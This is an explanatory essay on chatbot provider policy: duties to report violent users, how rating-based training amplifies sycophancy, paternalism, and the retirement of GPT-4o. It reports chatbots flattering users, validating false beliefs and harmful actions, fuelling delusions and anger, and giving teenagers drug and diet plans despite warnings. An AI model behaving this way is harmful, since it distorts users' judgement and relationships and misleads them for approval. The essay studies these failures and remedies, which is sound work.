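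In the other case, a woman says ChatGPT fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that OpenAI had flagged him for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons" but warned none of the people named in his chats. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not decide whether her claims were true.

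### The comparison with a therapist's duty

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like a psychotherapist's because some people, including Van Rootselaar, used ChatGPT as a kind of therapist. This argument is based on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

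The court ruled that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court held that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", though it accepted that therapy needs confidentiality.

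The duty rests on two things that are weaker or missing in OpenAI's case, and one is a professional relationship. People generally have no legal duty to control what others do, but the court made an exception because of the relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist is trained to assess patients, meets them in person and can ask follow-up questions, whereas OpenAI's reviewers read text from someone they have never met. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI argues that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

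That description is correct, but it does not settle what OpenAI should do. To a potential victim, a licence matters less than whether somebody knew of the danger and could have acted. Stacey's argument is strongest when a company encourages people to confide in its chatbot, and weaker when a user treats a general-purpose tool as a therapist without encouragement.

A duty to warn also depends on there being an identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood. Officials released him without warning anyone, and he killed a boy within a day. California's supreme court ruled that the county had no duty to warn, because he had threatened no particular child. Under a later state law, therapists can be liable for failing to protect people from a patient only if the patient has made a serious threat against a "reasonably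 identifiable" victim.

Someone who plans to attack a school or a crowd may never name a victim, so calling the police makes more sense than warning individuals. A duty to call them would extend *Tarasoff* considerably. The alleged stalking case looks more like *Tarasoff*, because the woman says that OpenAI had chats with names in them.

*Tarasoff* also complicates British Columbia's claim about a single phone call. The psychologist did contact the police, and Poddar still killed Tarasoff.

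### The case for reporting more users

The main argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attack is so much worse than an unnecessary police visit. Let p be the chance that a user will really attack someone, q the chance that a report would prevent the attack, B the benefit of preventing it and C the harm that a report does. Reporting is worthwhile if

p × q × B > C

Suppose that preventing an attack does 10,000 times as much good as a report does harm, and that police would stop one in ten of the attacks reported to them. Reporting then does more good than harm whenever p, the probability of an attack, is above 1 in 1,000, so a provider that waited until an attack was likely would wait far too long.

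Police can also combine a chat with information the provider lacks, such as whether the person owns guns or has threatened someone before. A message that seems ambiguous to OpenAI may alarm an officer who has already visited the person's house. Under its old threshold, OpenAI had to judge how imminent an attack was from the text alone.

Potential victims have no say in how OpenAI sets its threshold for reporting users, and the company bears only part of the harm if the threshold is wrong. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that only those who profit from the technology examine AI companies' safety systems. He wants the law to require these companies to report violent threats.

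### The case against reporting more users

The same calculation also shows the harm a low threshold can do. Of every 1,000 users who only just meet a threshold of 1 in 1,000, 999 would never have attacked anyone. Some would be novelists or gamers, and others would be describing an intrusive thought that horrifies them. Sending armed police to someone in a mental health crisis can endanger them, and a police record can affect a teenager's life for years.

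More reports can also make each one less useful. If police receive so many that they stop only one reported attack in 100, the break-even point in the example rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

Surveillance is a broader concern. People ask chatbots about subjects they would not raise with their families, and a rule that sends more of those conversations to the police gives the state access to private thoughts without a warrant. A reporting procedure agreed with Canada would be dangerous in a country that jails people for criticising the government. Police forces also sometimes misuse the models themselves. OpenAI's misuse report describes accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement.

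People may also stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police will hear about it. Justice William Clark made this argument about therapists in his *Tarasoff* dissent, warning that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment and that violence could then increase. For chatbots, the argument depends on whether talking to one makes a violent person less dangerous. A good reply might calm someone down or persuade them to get help, but the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied include replies that encouraged violence. If the Tumbler Ridge filings are accurate, keeping Van Rootselaar talking to ChatGPT did not make anyone safer.

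People who stop telling a model about their violent thoughts would be hard to count because they leave no messages on the subject. A provider could check whether conversations about violent thoughts fell after it announced a stricter policy, but it could not tell how many of the users who stopped had found help elsewhere, moved to a model on their own computer or kept their thoughts to themselves.

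These objections are strongest against reporting people based on an automated flag. They are weaker in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where several trained reviewers had reportedly read the conversations and wanted to call the police. For such cases, OpenAI seems right to have stopped expecting users to state a target, means and time before it reports them. A provider could also require an outside expert's opinion before managers overrule reviewers who want to make a report. If the danger is serious but not immediate, a local crisis team, where one exists, may be a better first contact than armed officers.

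Providers need to know what happens after a referral to set the threshold for reporting users well. If the police never report back, a provider cannot tell whether it is reporting dangerous people or frightening harmless ones. Police could return a simple result for each case, such as "no concern", "person received help" or "credible threat", and providers could publish the totals without naming anyone.

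## Why user ratings can reward harmful responses

Providers rarely learn what happened after a conversation. They learn much more often whether the user liked a reply, because apps such as ChatGPT and Claude have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If a company uses those ratings in training, its model can become more likely to give replies that users like at first but that harm them later.

A click records a user's immediate preference, what they choose or rate highly at the moment of use. This may differ from their considered preference, what they would want if they had the relevant facts and time to reflect. The best-studied result of this mismatch is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support.

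### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

Ratings can affect a chatbot in four steps:

1. People rate replies, or choose the better of two.
2. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each reply a score.
3. Training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.
4. An A/B test checks whether users like the new version.

The standard method for step 2 sets the scores r_A and r_B so that the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with them, its score must be higher than the other reply's by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

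Step 3 can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows this mathematically. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. In the paper's idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the company pushes the chatbot towards high scores.

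Suppose a chatbot agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time before training, and agreeing always scores 0.41 higher than correcting them. With β = 1, the chatbot will agree 39% of the time after training. With β = 5, it will agree 76% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the correction.

The effect is much smaller if the chatbot rarely agreed with a particular mistake before training, because there is little to amplify. It reverses if raters prefer corrections. When Shapira and colleagues tested real models, they often found higher scores for agreement, and the difference in scores predicted which way the chatbot's behaviour would shift. Companies also combine ratings with other reward signals, such as accuracy checks, which can limit sycophancy.

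### A cost that arrives after the rating

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and asks a chatbot whether to send an angry message. One reply tells her she is right and sharpens the wording. The other asks how her sister might see the quarrel and suggests waiting a day. Users in her position rate the first reply 8 out of 10 and the second 6. But the first leads to a lasting rift 30% of the time, compared with 5% for the second, and the users would later count a rift as a loss of 10 points.

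| Reply | Rating on the spot | Chance of a rift | Rating minus expected later cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 8 | 30% | 8 − 0.30 × 10 = 5.0 |
| Suggests waiting | 6 | 5% | 6 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.5 |

The ranking changes only if people would consider a rift worse than losing 8 points (2 / 0.25). If they would mind it less than that, the reply they liked at first is the better one.

If a woman gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up and then sends her sister a message based on it that causes a rift, her rating doesn't reflect the rift. Her sister doesn't rate the reply at all. The reward model learns that people like such replies, and training produces more of them. An A/B test that also measures how much people use the product may favor these replies too, because someone who has just lost touch with her sister may talk to the chatbot more.

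A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that companies that choose updates through A/B testing will select for models that keep people coming back. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for. The company also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That is often a fair inference, but people also return to things they depend on.

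### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on April 24, 2025. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, new ways of using memory and feedback, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had reason to expect the new signal to help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

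The new version generally did well on the fixed test sets, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked it. Nobody had told the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about a vague sense that something was off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

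Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which was the quickest way to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On May 2, OpenAI added that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory also seemed to worsen sycophancy in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

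OpenAI described this as an early assessment. It did not report results from training the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem that signal caused.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward signal. If a company trains a model to win users' approval, the model will probably do well on a test of users' approval. The expert testers' unease was more useful because it came from a different source. OpenAI has since promised to let personality problems, including impressions like these, block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

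The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy is most likely when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Someone who asks about their own business plan wants it to be good, whereas a paid rater judging a stranger's plan has no such stake.

At least one other company besides OpenAI has noticed that users dislike candour. Former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin has said that developers deliberately trained sycophancy into a model after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

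### How strongly raters favour agreement

The best evidence against blaming ratings for everything comes from researchers at Meta, which makes chatbots. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of people's choices between replies. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

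The preferred and rejected replies were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with correct claims, as a good chatbot should.

But Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two replies and vote for one, was a large exception to the average. When users there made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a collection from raters in five countries, the less agreeable reply won slightly more often, by 2.3 points. The two datasets had different instructions, conversations and raters, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

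Even a weak average preference for agreement can have a strong effect on the model. In the worked example, hard training turned a 60% preference into 76% agreement, and the figure for two of the three collections is close to 60%. A reward model can also learn to reward agreement from many examples where the claim is valid, and then reward agreement with invalid claims too.

Companies increasingly use a language model instead of people to grade replies, with a written list of qualities to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that these lists can also make a model more sycophantic. A small model trained with lists that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when it was trained with lists that played those values down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random increased inappropriate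 agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

Personal information had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, without any new ratings or training.

Companies might have a reason to build sycophantic models even if nobody rewarded agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised. If users are much more likely to check answers that surprise them, the company does best by shading some answers towards what users already believe. If users check all answers equally often, it does best by exaggerating in the other direction. This result is theoretical and doesn't show that any company behaves this way.

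### What agreeable advice does to people

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, began studying chatbots' personal advice after hearing that students were using them to write break-up texts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did.

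The test had three parts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often. The second part used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of them, the community had decided that the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 harmful actions, which included lying and forging a signature.

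The figure "49% more often" probably understates the gap, because it seems to be a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. The Decoder reports that the models scored 38 to 55 points above the human score of 39% on the general questions. The models also varied a lot on the Reddit posts, where Gemini sided with the user 18% of the time and Qwen 79%.

One Reddit user posted that they had left their rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top answer pointed out that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

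The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
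|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The figures compare people who got the sycophantic reply with those who got the critical one. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and half of those with the sycophantic chatbot apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with three-quarters of those with the critical one.

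Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality. They also had more trust in the sycophantic chatbot's competence and integrity, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Training a model on user ratings like these would reinforce sycophancy.

Two simple remedies failed. Cheng and colleagues rewrote some replies in a neutral, machine-like tone, but this did not significantly change how right participants believed they were or how willing they were to make amends. Labeling replies as AI-written didn't help either. Participants trusted them less than the same words labeled as human-written, but the replies influenced them just as much.

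Participants also seem not to have noticed the bias. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that they judged the sycophantic and critical chatbots equally objective. The sycophantic replies rarely told users directly that they were right and often used neutral, academic language. Sycophancy also had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

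These experiments are good evidence of an effect because participants were randomly assigned to the replies they got. But there was no neutral condition, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. A person who talked to nobody might have been just as unwilling to apologise as one who talked to the sycophantic chatbot. The team measured intentions straight after a single conversation and didn't check whether participants later made up with the other person. The effects were also smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use.

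Strangers on Reddit may also be too harsh a standard, since a friend, like a chatbot, would often take your side. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the study in a letter to *Science* in July 2026. Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences, as quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues grant that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often expect a neutral opinion, and their results held when they used paid online raters instead of Reddit's verdicts.

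### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for a broader problem in their 1.5 million Claude conversations, which they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense if their beliefs about reality are wrong, or if their judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Since a transcript can't fully reveal anyone's values, the team mostly rated the potential for three kinds of distortion:

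- Reality distortion, as when the chatbot confirms a user's belief in a government plot.
- Value judgement distortion, as when someone relies on the chatbot to decide whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion, as when someone lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write their romantic messages word for word.

Severe cases of each kind occurred in less than 0.1% of conversations. Severe reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076%. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

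Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, and outright invention was rarer. Typically, the user asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did, and the user then made a larger claim based on it. These conversations tended to escalate, while those with the other two kinds of distortion mostly stayed at the same level, as people asked for one verdict or script after another.

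The team also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

The ratings depended on whether people noticed a problem. Some users who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted wrote "it wasn't me", and conversations with signs of such actions had below-average ratings. Other users adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, and their conversations had above-average ratings. Ratings can therefore alert a company to harm that users recognise, but users who have adopted a false belief may rate the conversation positively.

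Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. The other findings concern potential harm. The study is observational, so it can't show that the distortion caused the high ratings. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply, and people who rate responses may differ from those who don't. But the pattern held across topics, so it is less likely that the ratings differed simply because people enjoy talking about relationships more than software.

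Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models had learned the same bias. They wrote 360 prompts that invited distorting replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Its picks were about as likely to be distorting as replies chosen at random, so it neither favoured nor discouraged distortion. Anthropic had trained the model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not favour distortion.

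### When ratings are right

Ratings give a company information it would struggle to get elsewhere. A programmer who clicks thumbs-down because the code crashed is almost certainly right. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models rewrote replies with or without users' comments. With the comments, more of the changes improved the content rather than just the style. But the larger model produced better replies without the comments, so feedback does not always help.

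*Learning through Discernment* (2026) sensibly proposes that systems that learn from their users should trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. By this rule, a company could give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a lot of weight for code and recipes, and much less for medical advice or responses to one-sided accounts of a quarrel.

Some users also want to defer to a chatbot. Someone who finds condolence letters painful may happily let a chatbot write one and never regret it. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they do not consider deference harmful in itself. Comfort also has value in the moment, even if it changes nothing later.

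This defence is strongest when people know what they are getting, as when a user asks for a pep talk. But the participants in Cheng's experiments thought the flattering chatbot was as objective as the critical one, so their higher ratings for the flattering one don't show that they knowingly preferred flattery to an honest opinion.

### Alternatives to rating on the spot

A company could keep using the ratings but correct for their bias. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. In the earlier example, taking 0.41 points off every reply that agrees with a mistaken user would keep the rate at 30%, however hard the company trains the model. To apply the penalty, the company would have to recognise when a user is mistaken, which is much easier for an arithmetic question than for a family dispute.

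Another approach is to grade replies against written principles. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was also higher when users pushed back. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users did this. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave.

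The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when each had to continue real conversations about relationship advice in which an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic. Anthropic also made other changes between the two models, so it does not claim that the new training caused the improvement. This method also relies on a language model's judgement, and the Meta experiment shows that a grading list full of kind-sounding values can encourage sycophancy.

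Delayed ratings address the timing problem. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcome before asking for a rating. If a chatbot recommends a product, the rater first sees whether it had the features the buyer needed. This is quick and exposes nobody to a bad purchase, but how well it works depends on how accurately the simulation predicts what would really happen.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried delayed ratings with real events. They built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, and to reconsider that rating when the extension detects a related event. For example, if someone asks for travel advice and later receives a booking confirmation, the extension prompts them to say whether they would now rate the advice differently.

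Eight people used it for two weeks. Of their 182 recorded conversations, 71 led to a second rating. Trust was one of the qualities people reassessed most, and most of the changes were downward, often after they had checked other sources. This shows that the method can work, but eight people are too few to show how much ratings change in general. The method also requires software that reads people's browsing and email, though participants could choose whether to share their browsing history.

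Companies could also learn from what people do, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. *Learning through Discernment* points out that politeness doesn't distort this evidence, because a user who thanks the chatbot for a bad recommendation still won't buy anything. But people return things for many reasons, and purchase records don't show harms such as a user losing touch with a sister.

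The most ambitious proposal is to train chatbots for people's well-being. *Position* (2026) argues for this and says that short-term ratings teach models to confuse emotional support with endorsement of what the user believes. OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. After the April update, it said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025 it announced, without giving results, that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

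User well-being is hard to use as a reward signal. A user may exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot between two monthly questionnaires, and if the second score is higher, nobody can tell which reply was responsible. A new job or an illness can easily affect the score more than all the replies combined. A model rewarded when people report feeling well might also learn to flatter them shortly before the questionnaire.

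Companies could more easily use well-being to decide whether to launch an update. Suppose a new version raises the share of users who have a serious falling-out within a month from 5% to 6%. If the company asked users a month later, an A/B test with about 8,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find 16,000 volunteers, although those who had fallen out with someone might be the least willing to reply. The answers would give the company information that thumbs-up ratings can't provide.

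## When honouring a preference conflicts with preventing harm

A company can survey users a month later and learn that they regretted some of their requests, but this won't tell it how its chatbot should respond when someone makes a request. Always complying will sometimes help people hurt themselves, while refusing whenever harm seems possible will treat millions of capable adults as unable to decide for themselves.

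Philosophers discuss this choice as a question of paternalism. A person or institution acts paternalistically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it, when it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, only because it believes this will be good for them.

### The case for deferring to users

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument against paternalism. Mill holds that people answer to society only for conduct that harms others. When only their own interests are at stake, other people may advise or persuade them but not force them. A person's "voluntary choice is evidence that what he so chooses is desirable" to him, or at least endurable, and nobody else can judge whether his reasons justify the risk.

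For a chatbot, the argument needs five premises:

1. The user is competent, meaning an adult who can think clearly at the time.
2. The user knows the relevant risk.
3. The user bears the cost if things go wrong.
4. The user would stand by the choice on reflection.
5. The product did not itself bring the user to the choice.

If all five are true, the provider should do what the user asks. Mill makes exceptions for children and delirious people, for hidden dangers and for harm to others, and he is wary of sellers who profit from excess, although he does not set out this list himself. He says less about reflection, but his reasoning covers it, because a choice that someone would disown the next morning is poor evidence of what is good for them.

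Mill was writing about the power of the state and public opinion. A chatbot's refusal to write something usually restricts liberty much less than a law does, because people can still write it themselves. The difference shrinks when one company serves a billion people a week, or when someone has organised their work or evenings around its product.

### How each premise can fail

Suppose a man who has barely slept for three nights asks a chatbot to help him resign and put his savings into an invention. The provider would normally have no reason to interfere with an adult's decision like this. But he may be in a manic episode, and Mill makes an exception for anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents clear thought. He may lose his job and savings if the chatbot helps him, but refusing would insult an entrepreneur who was healthy and simply excited.

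Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can combine two medicines, and the provider's tests show that the model often misses the interaction between them. She may be clear-headed and know that chatbots make mistakes, but she lacks the fact that matters most to her choice. She wants a quick answer and does not want to be poisoned, and only the provider knows that these wishes conflict.

Sometimes honouring one person's preference could harm someone else. A father who distrusts doctors might ask a chatbot to confirm that his daughter can stop using her asthma inhaler. Even if he is sincere and well informed, his willingness to take the risk doesn't justify imposing it on her. Protecting the daughter is not paternalism towards him, and Mill's argument doesn't entitle him to the chatbot's help.

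Conflicts over reflection are often mild. For example, a student pays for a course to learn Spanish, then asks a chatbot to do the exercises. If the chatbot suggests that she try the first one herself, it is appealing to her own aim. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judging a person's choice by standards within their own point of view from judging it by standards wholly outside it. Holding the student to her own goal is easier to defend than deciding that everyone ought to learn a language. But she may have changed her mind about the course, and she knows that better than the provider does.

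A product can create the preference it satisfies. Suppose a lonely user says goodnight to a companion chatbot, which replies that it will miss her, and she stays for another hour. The provider learns little from this about what is good for her, because she might have gone to bed if the chatbot had just said goodnight. Ratings have the same problem, since people in the studies by Cheng and by Sharma often liked the replies that distorted their judgement.

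### The unsafe bridge, and what a warning can fix

Mill imagines a man about to step onto a bridge that is certain to give way, with no time to warn him. Anyone may pull him back, because liberty means doing what one wants, and he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, he may have a good reason to cross, so bystanders should warn him and let him go ahead, unless he is a child or cannot think clearly.

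The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this exception into what he called soft paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, even if he means to die, a soft paternalist must let him, whereas a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg's test as whether the choice is "substantially voluntary".

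Providers train chatbots to discourage suicide whoever is asking, which looks like hard paternalism. A soft paternalist could defend most of this policy. People know that depression can distort their judgement, so they might agree in advance to a short delay while someone finds out whether they are depressed. A chatbot cannot diagnose depression, but it can encourage a person to wait and help them reach someone who can.

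Unlike the bystander at the bridge, a chatbot nearly always has time to ask a question before it helps. But it cannot see the user or check the answer, and the man with the invention will probably reply that he has never thought more clearly.

Warnings are the mildest remedy. Mill accepted compulsory labels on poisons because he thought no buyer could want to be unaware that something is poisonous. A warning works best when people lack only knowledge. Unlike ChatGPT's general notice that it can make mistakes, "This model often misses interactions between these two medicines, so ask a pharmacist" gives the woman something to act on, provided the company has measured the risk.

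A warning will not restore the judgement of someone in a manic episode or protect a child whose father ignores it. It is also unlikely to undo an attachment that the product has already created, since AI labels did not weaken the effect of flattery in Cheng's experiments.

A company can also treat a warning as permission to continue. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour, then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use or very low-calorie diets.

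### GPT-4o as a test

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time, restored it for paying users within days because of protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

In its notice of January 29, OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for retiring GPT-4o. Newer models now had the improvements in personality and creative work that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company did not mention safety risks. But Wu notes that OpenAI had earlier said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance".

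Retiring a product because few people use it is not paternalism, since the company is not acting for the users' own good. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also had safety as an unstated reason. If it did, it overrode its users' choice without letting them dispute that reason.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that number would be half a million people. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so GPT-4o's share among people who could choose it must have been higher than 0.1%.

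**The users' case**

The movement's best argument, which starts from the premises above, is that nobody was better placed than GPT-4o's defenders to judge whether GPT-5 was an adequate substitute. As far as anyone knows, they were mostly adults. Many had used GPT-4o long enough to know what it did for them, and had tried its replacement.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person who used GPT-4o as a creative partner called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and a third compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate.

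Withdrawing GPT-4o could also do harm. Some users said it calmed them when they were depressed, and in August 2025 they lost it overnight. If OpenAI had been trying to protect people who depended on the model, removing it abruptly would have been hardest on them.

Wu collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that language models could interpret, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it:

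| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the fairness of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could contain two reasons. In 46% of the posts that contained a demand, users asked OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% in which they asked for access to GPT-4o.

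These posts are good evidence of what the movement argued, but not of what GPT-4o's users thought in general. They came from 6,270 accounts, averaging about ten posts each, and people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag. A small OpenAI model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, using one human coder and 200 posts. Lai's sample came from just 381 accounts.

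**Did the premises hold?**

The protest lasted for months, which suggests that many users stood by their choice on reflection. It is less clear whether they knew the risk. OpenAI had mentioned emotional reliance, but its retirement notice included nothing that users could weigh against the benefits they described.

The hardest question is whether GPT-4o itself caused users to prefer it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. This is plausible, but it can become circular. If attachment shows that users cannot judge for themselves, every protest counts as further evidence against them, whatever reasons they give.

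A fairer test is whether people would keep the preference after learning how they acquired it. Someone who loves music because of an inspiring teacher will usually be grateful to the teacher, but someone who learns that a company trained a chatbot on ratings that favoured flattery may feel differently, or may like the chatbot anyway. OpenAI could have told GPT-4o's remaining users what it knew about the model's effects and asked them to choose again.

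That would not have protected everyone. As most users moved to newer models, people who depended heavily on GPT-4o probably made up a growing share of those who stayed, and these dependent users would have been the most likely to opt in. This is the best safety argument for retiring the model altogether. Users could have answered it only if OpenAI had made it publicly, with evidence.

Keeping an old model running also costs money, and paying for a subscription does not entitle anyone to the same model forever. But a company that makes a product people may depend on should plan for retiring it. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. These would help even if a company retired a model for purely commercial reasons.

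### A rule for acting on a flag

Providers face a smaller version of the same problem whenever software flags a user who may be in danger. Let p be the chance that the flag is right, e the share of the harm that a response would prevent, H the size of the harm, and C the cost of the response to a wrongly flagged user. The provider should act if

p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the average harm that the response prevents, and the right side is the average burden of false alarms. In the earlier crisis classifier example, about 8% of flags were right. If a response prevents 30% of the harm, the left side is 0.08 × 0.30 × H = 0.024H, and the right side is 0.92C.

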